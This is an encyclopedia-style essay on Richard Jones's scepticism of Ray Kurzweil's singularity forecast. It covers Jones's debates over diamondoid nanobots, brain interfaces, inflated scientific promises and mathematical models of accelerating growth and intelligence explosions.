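# Richard Jones's skepticism of the singularity and rapid AI takeoff

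## Richard Jones, Ray Kurzweil and the idea of a technological singularity

Richard A. L. Jones is a British physicist and writer on science policy. Since the 2000s he has argued against forecasts of a technological singularity, a supposed future point at which technology changes too fast for people to follow or foresee, usually because of superhuman artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known forecast is by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity in 2045, and much of Jones's criticism is directed at him. Jones's objections concern physical limits, costs and the time that research takes. He is a different person from the economists Charles I. Jones and Benjamin F. Jones, who also write about growth and technology.

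Jones's field is soft matter: polymers, gels, the large molecules of living cells and other materials that bend or flow easily at ordinary temperatures. He took his first degree and doctorate at Cambridge, worked at Cornell, and returned to Cambridge as a lecturer in 1989. He moved to the University of Sheffield in 1998, served as its pro-vice-chancellor for research and innovation from 2009 to 2016, and moved to the University of Manchester in 2020. According to his page, *About Richard Jones*, he retired in September 2025 and is now Manchester's emeritus professor of materials physics and innovation policy. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2006. From 2007 to 2009 he was the senior adviser on nanotechnology to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder (Danaylov, *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism*, 2016). Oxford University Press published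 his book for general readers, *Soft Machines: Nanotechnology and Life*, in 2004. Physics World's *Blog life* (2007) dates the first post on his blog, also called Soft Machines, to August 2004.

Jones came to the argument through nanotechnology. The American engineer Eric Drexler had proposed building rigid, atomically precise machines at the scale of molecules, an approach now called molecular nanotechnology, and his supporters pointed to living cells as proof that such machines could work. Jones agreed that cells prove an advanced nanotechnology is possible. But he argued that they do not support Drexler's rigid designs, because a cell's molecular machinery works in water, under physics very unlike that of steel machine tools. The Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* summarises his case in similar terms. In a comment that the blog Amor Mundi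 reprinted as *Richard Jones Is Talking Sense* (2009), he said that his critique began in the late 1990s and that he first dealt with Drexler's enthusiasts in about 2003–4.

In 2005 the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, invited Jones to a weekend meeting in San Francisco. *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* recalls that people were friendly but he felt uncomfortable. Most attendees expected Drexler's machines to arrive soon and to bring material abundance, an end to disease and old age, and a merger of people with intelligent machines. A specialist dispute about how molecules behave in water therefore bore on their forecast for humanity's future. The audience included internet millionaires, senior figures from the defence world and the occasional congressman, and Jones writes that twenty years later such beliefs have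 more political influence than he could have imagined.

### Singularity, intelligence explosion and takeoff

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. After von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, traces the idea from there to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who used it in a novel in 1986 and an essay in 1993. Vinge's singularity begins when greater-than-human intelligence is created. Vinge wrote in the essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, that developments once thought a million years off would then probably come within the century.

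An intelligence explosion is one mechanism that could bring this about. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing, gave the argument its standard form in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In 1962, Good had estimated that such a machine could be built by 1978 for about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

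Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and a rapid takeoff lasts months or a few years. Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years. Bostrom thinks it highly likely that the takeoff will be fast or moderate.

People often treat the three ideas as one, but one can be true without another. If every improvement in machine intelligence took much more effort than the one before, machines could go on designing their successors for decades, and Good's loop would exist without a rapid takeoff. A rapid takeoff could in principle follow from a human discovery, without machines designing anything. The claim that history will reach a point past which nobody can foresee events goes further than either idea, since it requires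 the new intelligence to change the world outside the computer. Thorstad similarly divides a singularity hypothesis into three parts, which are a choice of quantity, the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that the growth will end in a break in human history. An objection to one part may not apply to the others.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's argument for the singularity has more steps than Good's. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) says that most forecasts wrongly assume change will continue at today's pace, because an exponential curve looks like a straight line over a short stretch. He argues that technology, like biological evolution before it, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so the pace of progress rises exponentially. He adds that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put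 more money and effort into it, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself.

Kurzweil argues that a given method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, yields exponential growth until it has exhausted its potential, and then a different method takes over. His main evidence comes from computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century. They spanned five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth gives a straight line, his points curved upwards. Speed for a given price had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

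In the same essay, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end no later than 2019, and that computing would keep growing by other means. Showing that transistors have stopped shrinking on schedule therefore only confirms something he expected. To weaken his thesis, a critic must give a reason to doubt that a replacement will arrive in time and improve as fast.

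Kurzweil then extends his argument from computing to technology as a whole, where the evidence is thinner. He holds that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This claim requires a single measure of progress that covers fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil counts major steps, or "paradigm shifts", and finds the gaps between them shrinking, a pattern he also finds in lists of milestones from fifteen other sources. Becker objects that Kurzweil's chart of these milestones shows no exponential trend, only a countdown to the present drawn on a logarithmic scale. The objection is strong, because anybody who lists recent events in more detail than remote ones will get much the same picture, whatever the true pace of change.

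Kurzweil's thesis leads him to predict that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the business writer Tom Peters's website, he reasoned that researchers would have software models of every region of the brain by the late 2020s, and that by 2029 a thousand dollars would buy a thousand times the brain's computing power. He also predicts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. The merger depends on nanobots, hypothetical robots small enough to work inside the bloodstream or the brain. Nanobots are the part of the forecast that Jones had professional knowledge of.

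Kurzweil's singularity is less abrupt than its name suggests. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined, for example because it grows without limit as a finite date approaches. But Kurzweil says explicitly that growth rates in his singularity stay finite, though extremely large, and that the break in history appears only to people who have not enhanced their minds. His timetable also leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. This is much slower than the takeoffs Bostrom thinks likely, so a reader who finds Kurzweil's timetable too fast should object much more strongly to a takeoff of months.

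### Jones's writings on the subject

Jones's criticism is spread over magazine articles, lectures and blog posts. The main pieces are these:

- **June 2008:** *Rupturing the nanotech rapture*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on whether nanobots could do what Kurzweil expects of them.
- **February 2009:** blog posts including *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, which answers a reply to that article by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two advocates of Drexler's approach.
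- **Late 2014:** a lecture on responsible innovation and the post *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, where the worry is that innovation has become too slow.
- **Mid-2015:** a post on singularities and the mathematics of growth.
- **January 2016:** *Against Transhumanism*, a free 54-page e-book made from earlier pieces on nanotechnology, mind uploading and the origins of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death, by technology.
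- **May 2025:** *The economic impact of AI*, which sketches three scenarios, one of them an intelligence explosion.
- **2025:** *Moore's Law, past and future*, on the chips behind large AI models. The post carries no date, but Jones included it in his round-up of that year's writing.

Over these seventeen years, Jones shifted his criticism from the machines in Kurzweil's forecast to the growth assumptions behind it. An exchange from the start of the period shows why he needed to.

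### Is Kurzweil a fair target?

The June 2008 article was part of a mostly sceptical IEEE Spectrum special report on the singularity. Jones announced the report on his blog in *Coming soon (or not)*, and an argument began in the comments. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer and a director of the World Transhumanist Association, complained that "singularity" had so many meanings that critics attacked indiscriminately. A commenter named Steven said many of the articles would improve if the editors replaced "the singularity" throughout with "Ray Kurzweil's personal ideas".

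Steven thought most of what Kurzweil said made good sense, but that he went well beyond what was defensible in three areas: treating Moore's law as destiny, his spirituality, and his confidence about the order in which technologies would arrive. He said critics concentrated on these areas. He found Kurzweil too cautious about the effects of greater-than-human intelligence. Anissimov added that he and most self-described singularitarians rejected many of Kurzweil's ideas. He used "singularity" to mean smarter-than-human intelligence, much as Vinge had, and thought the idea was obviously coherent because humans are surely not the most intelligent things possible.

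Jones replied that a critic can only address "the published views of their most prominent spokesmen". He argued that a magazine with a large readership will start from a best-selling author, not from the website of a fringe organisation, and that if the movement thinks its spokesman is unrepresentative, it is up to the movement to correct this. He doubted that it would, because Kurzweil was about to release a film with interviews of other well-known singularitarians, and Jones did not expect any of them to point out his mistakes. He also suggested that a word with so many meanings might have no coherent idea behind it.

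This is a sound defence of the article, since the magazine had asked him to judge what nanotechnology could contribute to a singularity on Kurzweil's timescale, and he did so. It is weaker as a defence of wider conclusions. *Waiting for the Rapture*, IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the report, calls Kurzweil the leading spokesman for the "life-everlasting version" and mentions versions without immortality, so the magazine's editors knew that he spoke for only part of the movement. The variety of meanings also doesn't show that each of them is confused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who appeared in Kurzweil's film, separated several schools of thought about the singularity. LessWrong, a site he founded, lists Kurzweil's accelerating change and Vinge's unforeseeable future as different schools, and refuting the first does little to refute the second.

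However, if the singularity is just the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, as Anissimov defines it, the word implies nothing about how soon it will come or how fast anything will happen afterwards. This definition avoids the objections to Kurzweil, but it no longer predicts an upheaval. Predicting one requires a further premise about growth, which sceptics can dispute without mentioning Kurzweil or nanobots. Thorstad, for example, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only how fast they would improve from there.

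Jones acknowledged the gap in his case early in the thread. He wrote that his main critique was of Drexler's mechanical vision of nanotechnology, which he considered a legitimate target because it was central to the package that Kurzweil and others were offering. He could "quite see" how somebody might construct a singularity without it, and said he might have "some different arguments" against that version, but he did not specify them.

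The concession matters more now than it did in 2008, because today's takeoff scenarios mostly start with software. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a survey of such arguments by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an intelligence explosion that begins with feedback in algorithms, as AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Jones described the scenario in similar terms in 2025. AI runs systematic computer experiments to find better methods of machine learning, while automated laboratories speed up the rest of science and lead to new three-dimensional computing hardware. He thought such experiments were probably already happening. The scenario does not involve Drexler's machines. Jones did not dismiss it, and he called himself "deeply uncertain" about which of his three scenarios would come true.

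Jones's objections to nanobots do not rule out a takeoff that begins in software. They apply at a later stage, in forecasts where superintelligent machines use Drexler-style devices to rebuild the human body or the economy. To argue against the software loop itself, Jones has to rely on his later writing about growth and the supply of computing power.

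## What physics allows and what is likely soon: nanobots, brain interfaces and inflated promises

Jones doubts that nanobots of Drexler's kind are likely, especially in the near future. The editors of IEEE Spectrum overstated his view when they introduced his 2008 article on their contents page with the claim that nanobots "violate the laws of physics". The Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* points out that the article makes no such claim, and that Jones had written in his book *Soft Machines* that he did not think Drexler's approach contradicted any physical law.

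In 2009 Jones conceded that none of his objections "amounts to a proof of physical impossibility", but added that something physics permits need not be likely, let alone inevitable. He is firmer about dates. In an earlier blog post, *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he told a commenter that a 15-year timeline for Drexler's programme was "simply not credible", and in the 2008 article he did not expect nanotechnology to deliver the transhumanists' future within a century. He makes the same distinction between possibility and timing for mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. In *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones* (2016), the Italian transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco quotes him as suggesting "only very tentatively" that uploading is impossible in principle, but having no doubt that it will not happen to anyone now alive. The "your" in the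 title of Jones's essay on the subject, *Your mind will not be uploaded*, reflects this narrower claim about living people.

A working device would therefore answer Jones's skepticism, as would quick, steady progress towards one, but a calculation that a diamond gear could turn does not.

### Machines in warm water

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a fine point so close to a surface that electrons jump the gap, and it can also move single atoms. In 1989 researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name in xenon atoms. Jones used the example of a replacement pancreas to show how far this is from manufacturing. A human cell contains about 10^14 atoms and a pancreas has at least 80 billion cells, so the organ needs nearly 10^25 atoms. A machine that placed a billion atoms every second would take about 250 million years to build it. Drexler's solution was to use a great many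 machines. He first proposed "assemblers" that would build copies of themselves, and later a factory with countless tiny production lines.

The ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, already works much like an assembler. It reads a string of chemical instructions and joins amino acids in the order given. But Jones's objection to citing cells in support of rigid machines applies here too, because the ribosome relies on features of warm water that diamond gears would have to overcome.

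One of these is Brownian motion. Water molecules at body temperature strike everything at random. The impacts average out on a large object, but they make a particle a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide jitter, turn and flex constantly. In *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology*, Jones (2009) describes the effect on particles that propel themselves by a chemical reaction on one side. Such a particle moves in a straight line only until the impacts turn it, and after that it wanders. The time it takes to turn is proportional to the cube of its radius. This is roughly six seconds for a sphere two micrometres across, and six thousandths of a second for a sphere a tenth as wide.

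Viscosity also matters far more at this scale. The Reynolds number, which is density times speed times length divided by viscosity, compares an object's inertia with the drag of the fluid. It exceeds a million for a human swimmer and is about 0.00001 for something a micrometre long that moves ten micrometres a second. At such low values objects don't coast, and a swimmer that makes a stroke and then reverses it ends up where it started. Small objects also have a lot of surface for their volume, so the van der Waals force, a weak attraction between molecules, makes neighbouring parts stick together.

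Cells use all of this. Brownian motion carries molecules around the cell and keeps bringing them together until two that fit bind. A protein chain folds into a working shape under the weak attractions between its parts and the surrounding water, so the cell does not have to put each atom in place. Motor proteins turn random flexing into movement in one direction by coupling a change of shape to a chemical reaction. These methods need parts that bend, unlike a gear train, whose parts must keep their shape and not stick.

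Jones was hardly more optimistic about how soon his own kind of nanotechnology would arrive. In the same paper, he wrote that work on artificial versions of the cell's chemical sensing and information processing had only just begun, and that self-replication seemed "quite out of reach" for any synthetic system.

### The exchange with Freitas and Merkle

In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), Freitas and Merkle called Jones's points "research challenges, not showstoppers". ("Diamondoid" means made from diamond-like materials, and mechanosynthesis is chemistry done by pushing molecules into place.) They had known of such difficulties for years, and their book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) discusses the objection that the nanoscale is too "wiggly, squishy, and sticky" for machinery. In February 2009 Jones replied to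 their letter point by point, and they answered in the comments.

Jones asked what would stop proteins from clogging a nanobot's gears. Freitas and Merkle said that engineers can already control how strongly proteins stick to a surface, and that diamond is inert and biocompatible. Jones replied that the usual coating, a layer of polymer chains that stand up like the bristles of a brush, works well in the laboratory but poorly in the body. The body still clears drug capsules with this coating fairly quickly, for reasons nobody fully understood. Proteins also stick to the diamond-like coatings on medical implants. These coatings don't cause clots because they attract albumin more readily than fibrinogen, a protein that helps blood to clot. Freitas and Merkle agreed that nanobots would need a coating. The evidence favors Jones on this point, but a layer of albumin would not necessarily disable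 a machine whose gears are all inside.

Freitas and Merkle proposed putting the gears inside sealed housings, which moves the difficulty to the openings. They noted that most manufactured objects are made in a more controlled environment than the one they work in. Jones agreed that this is true of a computer chip, which is made in an ultra-clean factory and used in an untidy office, but only electrical signals pass in and out of a chip. A medical nanobot would have to exchange molecules with the blood while keeping water, oxygen and everything else away from its working parts. Drexler had outlined a "molecular mill" to do this, but Jones considered it no more than a rough sketch. Cells have pumps that select molecules, but these pumps are flexible and make mistakes.

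A supporter of Drexler's approach suggested in the comments that designers should aim for "6 sigma" reliability, which in industry means about 3.4 errors per million. At that rate, a device that took in a billion molecules would admit several thousand wrong ones, and Jones expects stray molecules to damage the mechanism irreversibly. Freitas and Merkle offered no design and agreed the problem was open. This problem looks like the most serious of Jones's objections, because a medical nanobot that exchanged nothing with the body would have little use.

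Freitas and Merkle pointed out that a diamond motor, unlike a biological one, does not need random thermal motion to run. Jones replied that such motion would probably harm the motor, and that nothing in the body can escape it. Drexler had calculated that the tip of a molecular arm would wander by less than the width of an atom. Jones accepts the method and agrees that the machines could not work without this precision, but he doubts that it is enough, because the mountings in a real machine would shake too, whereas the simulations by Drexler's supporters held the structures still at fixed points.

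The argument about friction also depends on stiffness. When two rigid crystals slide with their atoms out of step, friction can fall almost to zero. Physicists call this superlubricity, and Freitas and Merkle relied on it. Jones answered that diamond is stiff in bulk, but parts a few nanometres wide would be "rather floppy" at room temperature. Energy could then leak from the intended motion into random vibration, which is heat. He had also cited a 1992 simulation of sliding diamond surfaces that showed much more friction than Drexler had estimated. Both sides wanted simulations of friction in a properly designed machine.

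Jones disagreed most sharply with Freitas and Merkle about whether research on diamondoid machines had begun. Freitas and Merkle said there had been "zero years" of intense work. Jones objected that both had held research posts in the field, and that more than 1,300 papers had cited IBM's 1990 report on moving single atoms. They replied with figures: about $900,000 spent at the company Zyvex between 1999 and 2005, at most $100,000 from their own institute, and an average of no more than $150,000 a year over fifteen years. The United States was spending about a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology as a whole. They settled on describing the work as "modest research".

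The figures support them, since slow progress on so little money is weak evidence about whether the machines can work. But the figures also count against Kurzweil, because working nanobots in the brain by about 2030 were very unlikely if serious research had not started by 2009.

### Building with single atoms since 2009

The research then moved into a company. Damian Allis, a chemist who writes the website Somewhereville, joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 with two leading proponents of diamondoid nanotechnology. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the Canadian Bank Note Company bought Nanofactory in 2017, and it is now CBN Nano Technologies, based in Ottawa. For years its staff filed patents instead of writing journal articles. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) announced their first experimental paper, and two more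 followed in 2026, with Freitas and Merkle among the authors.

In an ordinary STM, a sharp tip scans a flat surface. The Ottawa group instead scatters tall molecules on a silicon wafer and holds a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule acts as a tip and images the chip. Each molecule also carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The operator removes the iodine with a voltage, lines the molecule up with the chosen spot, switches the voltage off and brings the two surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. Once the carbon pair has bonded to the chip, the operator pulls the surfaces apart, which breaks the bond between the pair and its molecule.

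In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed a carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts. They drew an X with nine pairs and extended single pairs into chains of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side took four steps, with success rates between 84 and 97 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives about 70 per cent for the whole sequence, so anything much larger will need a way to correct mistakes. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) also removed silicon atoms. A redesigned molecule, with a carbon atom in place of one germanium atom, succeeded in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin (−269 °C) and all 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C).

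These results partly meet the last of Jones's six challenges, which was to find a practical path from existing laboratory methods to Drexler's machines. Jones had said that Freitas's plan to use scanning probe microscopes was interesting science with formidable difficulties, and the group has now overcome some of them. But both papers describe small patterns on silicon, not moving machines, so Jones's questions about friction, motors and openings in a housing are still unanswered.

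Both experiments needed an ultra-high vacuum as well as low temperatures. Jones had written in 2008 that if rigid machines could work only in such conditions, their economic importance "would be virtually nil". Anissimov objected in the comments on Jones's blog that a factory able to mass-produce solar cells almost automatically would pay for its own refrigeration. Jones replied that commercial processes that need either very high vacuum or liquid helium are "very, very painful and expensive". Anissimov may be right about factories, but a nanobot in the body has to work at 37 °C.

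Self-assembling nanotechnology, which Jones favoured, has reached patients. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* recounts that the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 depend on lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty capsules that carry the RNA into the body. They resemble the drug carriers Jones expected, but not the later devices he hoped would respond to their surroundings and perform simple logic.

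Kurzweil's date for nanobots in the brain is about three years away, and Jones has nearly won that argument. Jones's forecast for the next century is much bolder. It assumes that research will continue at roughly its past pace, which believers in an intelligence explosion deny.

### Kurzweil's sources on brain interfaces

In February 2009 Jones looked up the papers behind one of Kurzweil's predictions, that by 2030 nanobots would provide "fully immersive, totally convincing virtual reality". Kurzweil had written that electronic devices could already communicate with neurons in both directions without touching them, and had given two examples.

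The first was the work of Peter Fromherz at the Max Planck Institute, who had built transistors that communicated with neurons. Jones confirmed that they could both detect a neuron's firing and trigger it. But the neurons had to be in direct contact with the transistor, so Fromherz grew them on the chip. The method therefore worked for flat layers of cultured cells but not for a living brain, and Jones found it hard to see how anyone could adapt it.

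The second was a 2001 paper on quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals. Kurzweil said the researchers had shown "non-invasive communication between neurons and electronics". They had shown how to attach the dots to the surface of neurons, and had suggested that future devices "could" control neurons. Jones looked through later papers that cited this one and found no progress towards that goal.

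Jones called the passage "fairly randomly chosen", and one passage can't show how reliable the rest of the book is. But in it Kurzweil presents a hope as a result, on a point his forecast depends on. Nanobots that needed neurons grown to fit them would not work in an existing brain.

### The economy of promises

Kurzweil is an extreme case of a habit of making inflated promises that Jones also finds among his own colleagues. In the 2008 essay *The Economy of Promises*, Jones used the example of the US National Cancer Institute's plan for nanotechnology, which opens with the goal of "eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015". The plan never states that nanotechnology will achieve this, but Jones asked whether it was wise to make it so easy for readers to think it did.

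He describes how such claims grow. A scientist publishes a solid but unspectacular result. The university's press office removes the cautious language and announces that the work "could" revolutionise medicine. Journalists, who have little room for caveats, then report this as almost certain. For comment, they turn to articulate experts who are willing to promise a lot, but who are often not the most knowledgeable.

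Scientists also have reasons to exaggerate. Funding agencies increasingly want research with economic impact, so applicants promise it. They can justify this to themselves because science as a whole produces large benefits, even if their own project probably won't. The argument explains how a field can oversell itself without anyone telling an outright lie. It doesn't show which promises are false, because scientists with sound projects also need grants and have the same reason to promise impact.

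### Religious hopes of an end time

Jones also attributes the singularity's appeal to its resemblance to older religious hopes. In the 2008 blog discussion he compared the singularity to the apocalypse, an idea that has run through Christian, Jewish and Islamic thought for at least a thousand years. He cited the historian Norman Cohn, who traced modern utopian politics, including communism, to earlier religious movements that expected the end of the world. Kurzweil himself calls the escape from our biological limits "an essentially spiritual undertaking".

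The commenter Steven replied that religions have produced so many ideas that any hope of going beyond human limits has a religious counterpart. Anissimov said that for many people the comparison with religion had become a substitute for thought. Both have a point, because a belief's origin does not determine whether it is true. Jones mentioned that Isaac Newton expected a religious apocalypse soon, and nobody rejects Newton's mechanics for that reason.

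Jones said that people have promised eternal life for a very long time, so anyone who knows this history should ask what is different now. He did not offer the history as a refutation of the singularity. His "crucial test" was whether the promise falls within our lifetimes. The suggestion that medicine may one day halt ageing is interesting, but telling possible donors that it will do so in time to save them is an emotional appeal, and he wants strong evidence before he believes it. This is a fair reason to examine the evidence more closely, but it does not replace that examination. The test also works better on hopes than on warnings, since few people want to believe that a machine will kill them.

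Some transhumanists accept Jones's account of the movement's roots. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) goes back to the Epic of Gilgamesh. In *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, Prisco (2015) agrees with Jones that the movement is essentially religious and owes much to British Marxist scientists and Russian mystics of space travel. But he rejects the charge that transhumanists think technology develops by itself, saying that he and those who think like him make plans rather than predictions.

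In his review of *Against Transhumanism* the following year, Prisco found Jones's predictions "more plausible than Kurzweil's". He thought that molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading would probably arrive in the time of our grandchildren or their grandchildren. He and Jones disagree much more about what to hope for than about dates. Prisco objected to Jones's worry that radical ideas such as uploading could distort scientific priorities, for example by drawing money away from research on brain diseases. He said that transhumanists are citizens, and that citizens who influence public spending are practising democracy. When one of Prisco's readers suggested that Jones was a transhumanist who had not yet realised it, Jones answered that he was "much too much of a miserable git". Prisco replied that the suggestion meant only that Jones was open to such technologies in principle, and added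 that he did not think they were imminent either.

### Technoscience bubbles and existential risk

In his 2014 lecture, *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, Jones described how a whole field can come to believe its own promises. He took the idea from Monika Gisler and Didier Sornette, who had argued that enthusiasts for the Human Genome Project encouraged one another into a commitment that no ordinary weighing of costs and benefits would have justified. A "technoscience bubble" of this kind starts from some genuinely interesting science. Jones suggested several signs of one:

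- Researchers ask for special funding so that their country will not fall behind in a global race.
- They announce the next industrial revolution and expect it far too soon.
- People with a financial interest predict markets worth billions.
- Worried observers describe the end of the world, which makes the field seem more important still.

He left his audience to compare the list with what people had written about biotechnology, nanotechnology, synthetic biology, AI, 3D printing, graphene and computational neuroscience.

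Much of the list fits AI. However, a technology that really was about to change the world would also attract national rivalry, investors and alarm, so we can't use these signs to tell an overrated field from an important one. A bubble can also leave something valuable behind, and Jones cited Britain's railways and the internet's optical fibre. He objected to the waste, because investors lose money when the bubble bursts and better projects go unfunded in the meantime.

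Earlier in the lecture he had discussed "grey goo", a scenario in which self-replicating nanobots escape from a laboratory and consume all life on Earth. He thought it very unlikely in the coming decades, and said this made him question "whose purposes are served" by such talk of existential risk. Judging by his list of signs, part of his answer seems to be that frightening stories advertise the technology. But he went straight on to say that people should worry about laboratories making germs more dangerous. He did not discuss in the lecture whether advanced AI would pursue the aims its makers intend, so his remark about grey goo is not a view on that question.

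A warning can be correct even if someone profits from it. A tobacco company's rivals may profit from research on lung cancer, but smoking still causes it. An unlikely catastrophe can also deserve study if it would be bad enough, although this argument needs some estimate of how unlikely it is. In *The Economy of Promises*, Jones drew on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann to describe what happens without such an estimate. If nobody can show that an outcome breaks a law of nature, people call it irresponsible to ignore its consequences and stop asking whether it is plausible.

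*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* recounts that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned of self-replicating machines in Wired magazine in 2000, and that Freitas then wrote a paper on the limits to their spread. Freitas, an advocate of nanobots, concluded that such a "grey goo" outbreak was possible, but that the replicators would give off so much heat that people could easily detect and stop them.

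## Exponential growth, runaway growth and the uneven pace of technologies

In his mid-2015 post *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, Jones uses the word "singularity" in its mathematical sense and gives the example of the function 1/(t − t₀), which grows without limit as the time t approaches the date t₀. Exponential growth, the pattern Kurzweil relies on, is growth by a constant fraction in each period. Jones's example is a team of engineers who must make a device 20 per cent better every year. The yearly gains get larger, but the device's performance is finite on every date. A true singularity requires the fractional growth rate itself to keep rising.

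A made-up example, not from Jones, shows how much this matters. Suppose the level of some technology, x, starts at 1 and grows according to dx/dt = 0.5·xᵖ, with time in years. The exponent p sets how strongly existing technology helps people build more of it. Growth begins at 50 per cent a year for any value of p.

| p | x after 1 year | x after 1.9 years | x after 2 years | Growth rate after 1.9 years |
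|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.18 | 2.25 | 34% a year |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 50% a year |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | no finite value | 1,000% a year |

With p = 1 the growth is exponential. With p = 0.5 the technology still improves, but its growth rate falls. With p = 2 it reaches infinity after exactly two years. After one year the three curves are still fairly close, so someone with only early, imprecise measurements could not be sure which curve the technology was on.

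Jones thought a rising growth rate was possible, because people use technology to develop technology, and faster computers help engineers design better processors. But as the parts of a processor shrink, each further step becomes harder. He asked whether the tools improve faster than the problems get harder, which has sometimes happened. Jones thinks innovations reinforced one another during the industrial revolution and the pace of change rose, but then settled at a higher level. In 2015 he was not sure that even one such rise was under way. He wrote "We shall see" about the expectation among believers in the singularity that true AI would change that.

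There is good evidence that research problems get harder over time. Thorstad cites an economic study that found the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving only because companies put far more people and money into research. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from who works on them. This is right, but AI could also increase the number of researchers very quickly, which can make up for the harder problems.

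### Very fast growth without infinity

Kurzweil and most takeoff theorists can reply that their arguments never required infinite growth. Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite, and a reader commented under Jones's post that Kurzweil's law is really an exponential of an exponential. Such a curve is also finite on every date, but its fractional growth rate keeps rising. Kurzweil had therefore already assumed the acceleration that Jones asked for, and the remaining dispute is whether it will continue.

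The speed of growth matters more in practice than whether it ever becomes infinite. Thorstad calculates that machine intelligence would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold if it doubled every two years. In a model of Bostrom's that does have a singularity, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, but the growth before that point would be alarming even if the singularity never happened.

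Jones also drew on his own field to explain what an infinity in a theory usually means. The physicist Sam Edwards described polymer molecules as threads that wiggle at every scale. His theory works very well at large scales but also produces infinities, because real molecules are made of atoms and stop wiggling below that size. Growth models can fail in the same way. A famous 1960 model, which Thorstad cites, fitted world population growth to a curve that reached infinity in 2026, but growth slowed down. However, we can infer from this only that something will stop runaway growth, possibly after a very large increase.

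### The time each cycle takes

In August 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which works out when AI research could produce a singularity. It discusses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

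Recent models apply this to AI by using A for efficiency, the amount of research an AI system can do with a given amount of computing. If AI systems do all the research, the effective number of researchers is the available computing multiplied by A. If computing is fixed, growth then depends on A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. This power corresponds to p in the example above, so growth runs away if λ is greater than β. In these models, the answer to Richard Jones's question about tools and problems depends on the sizes of λ and β.

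The Forethought paper adds that the equation treats progress as continuous, but an AI system has to finish helping to build its successor before the successor can start on the next one. If each cycle takes a fixed time, only a finite number fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity, however large the improvements are. A singularity requires cycles that shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total time approaches four years, at which point their speed becomes infinite.

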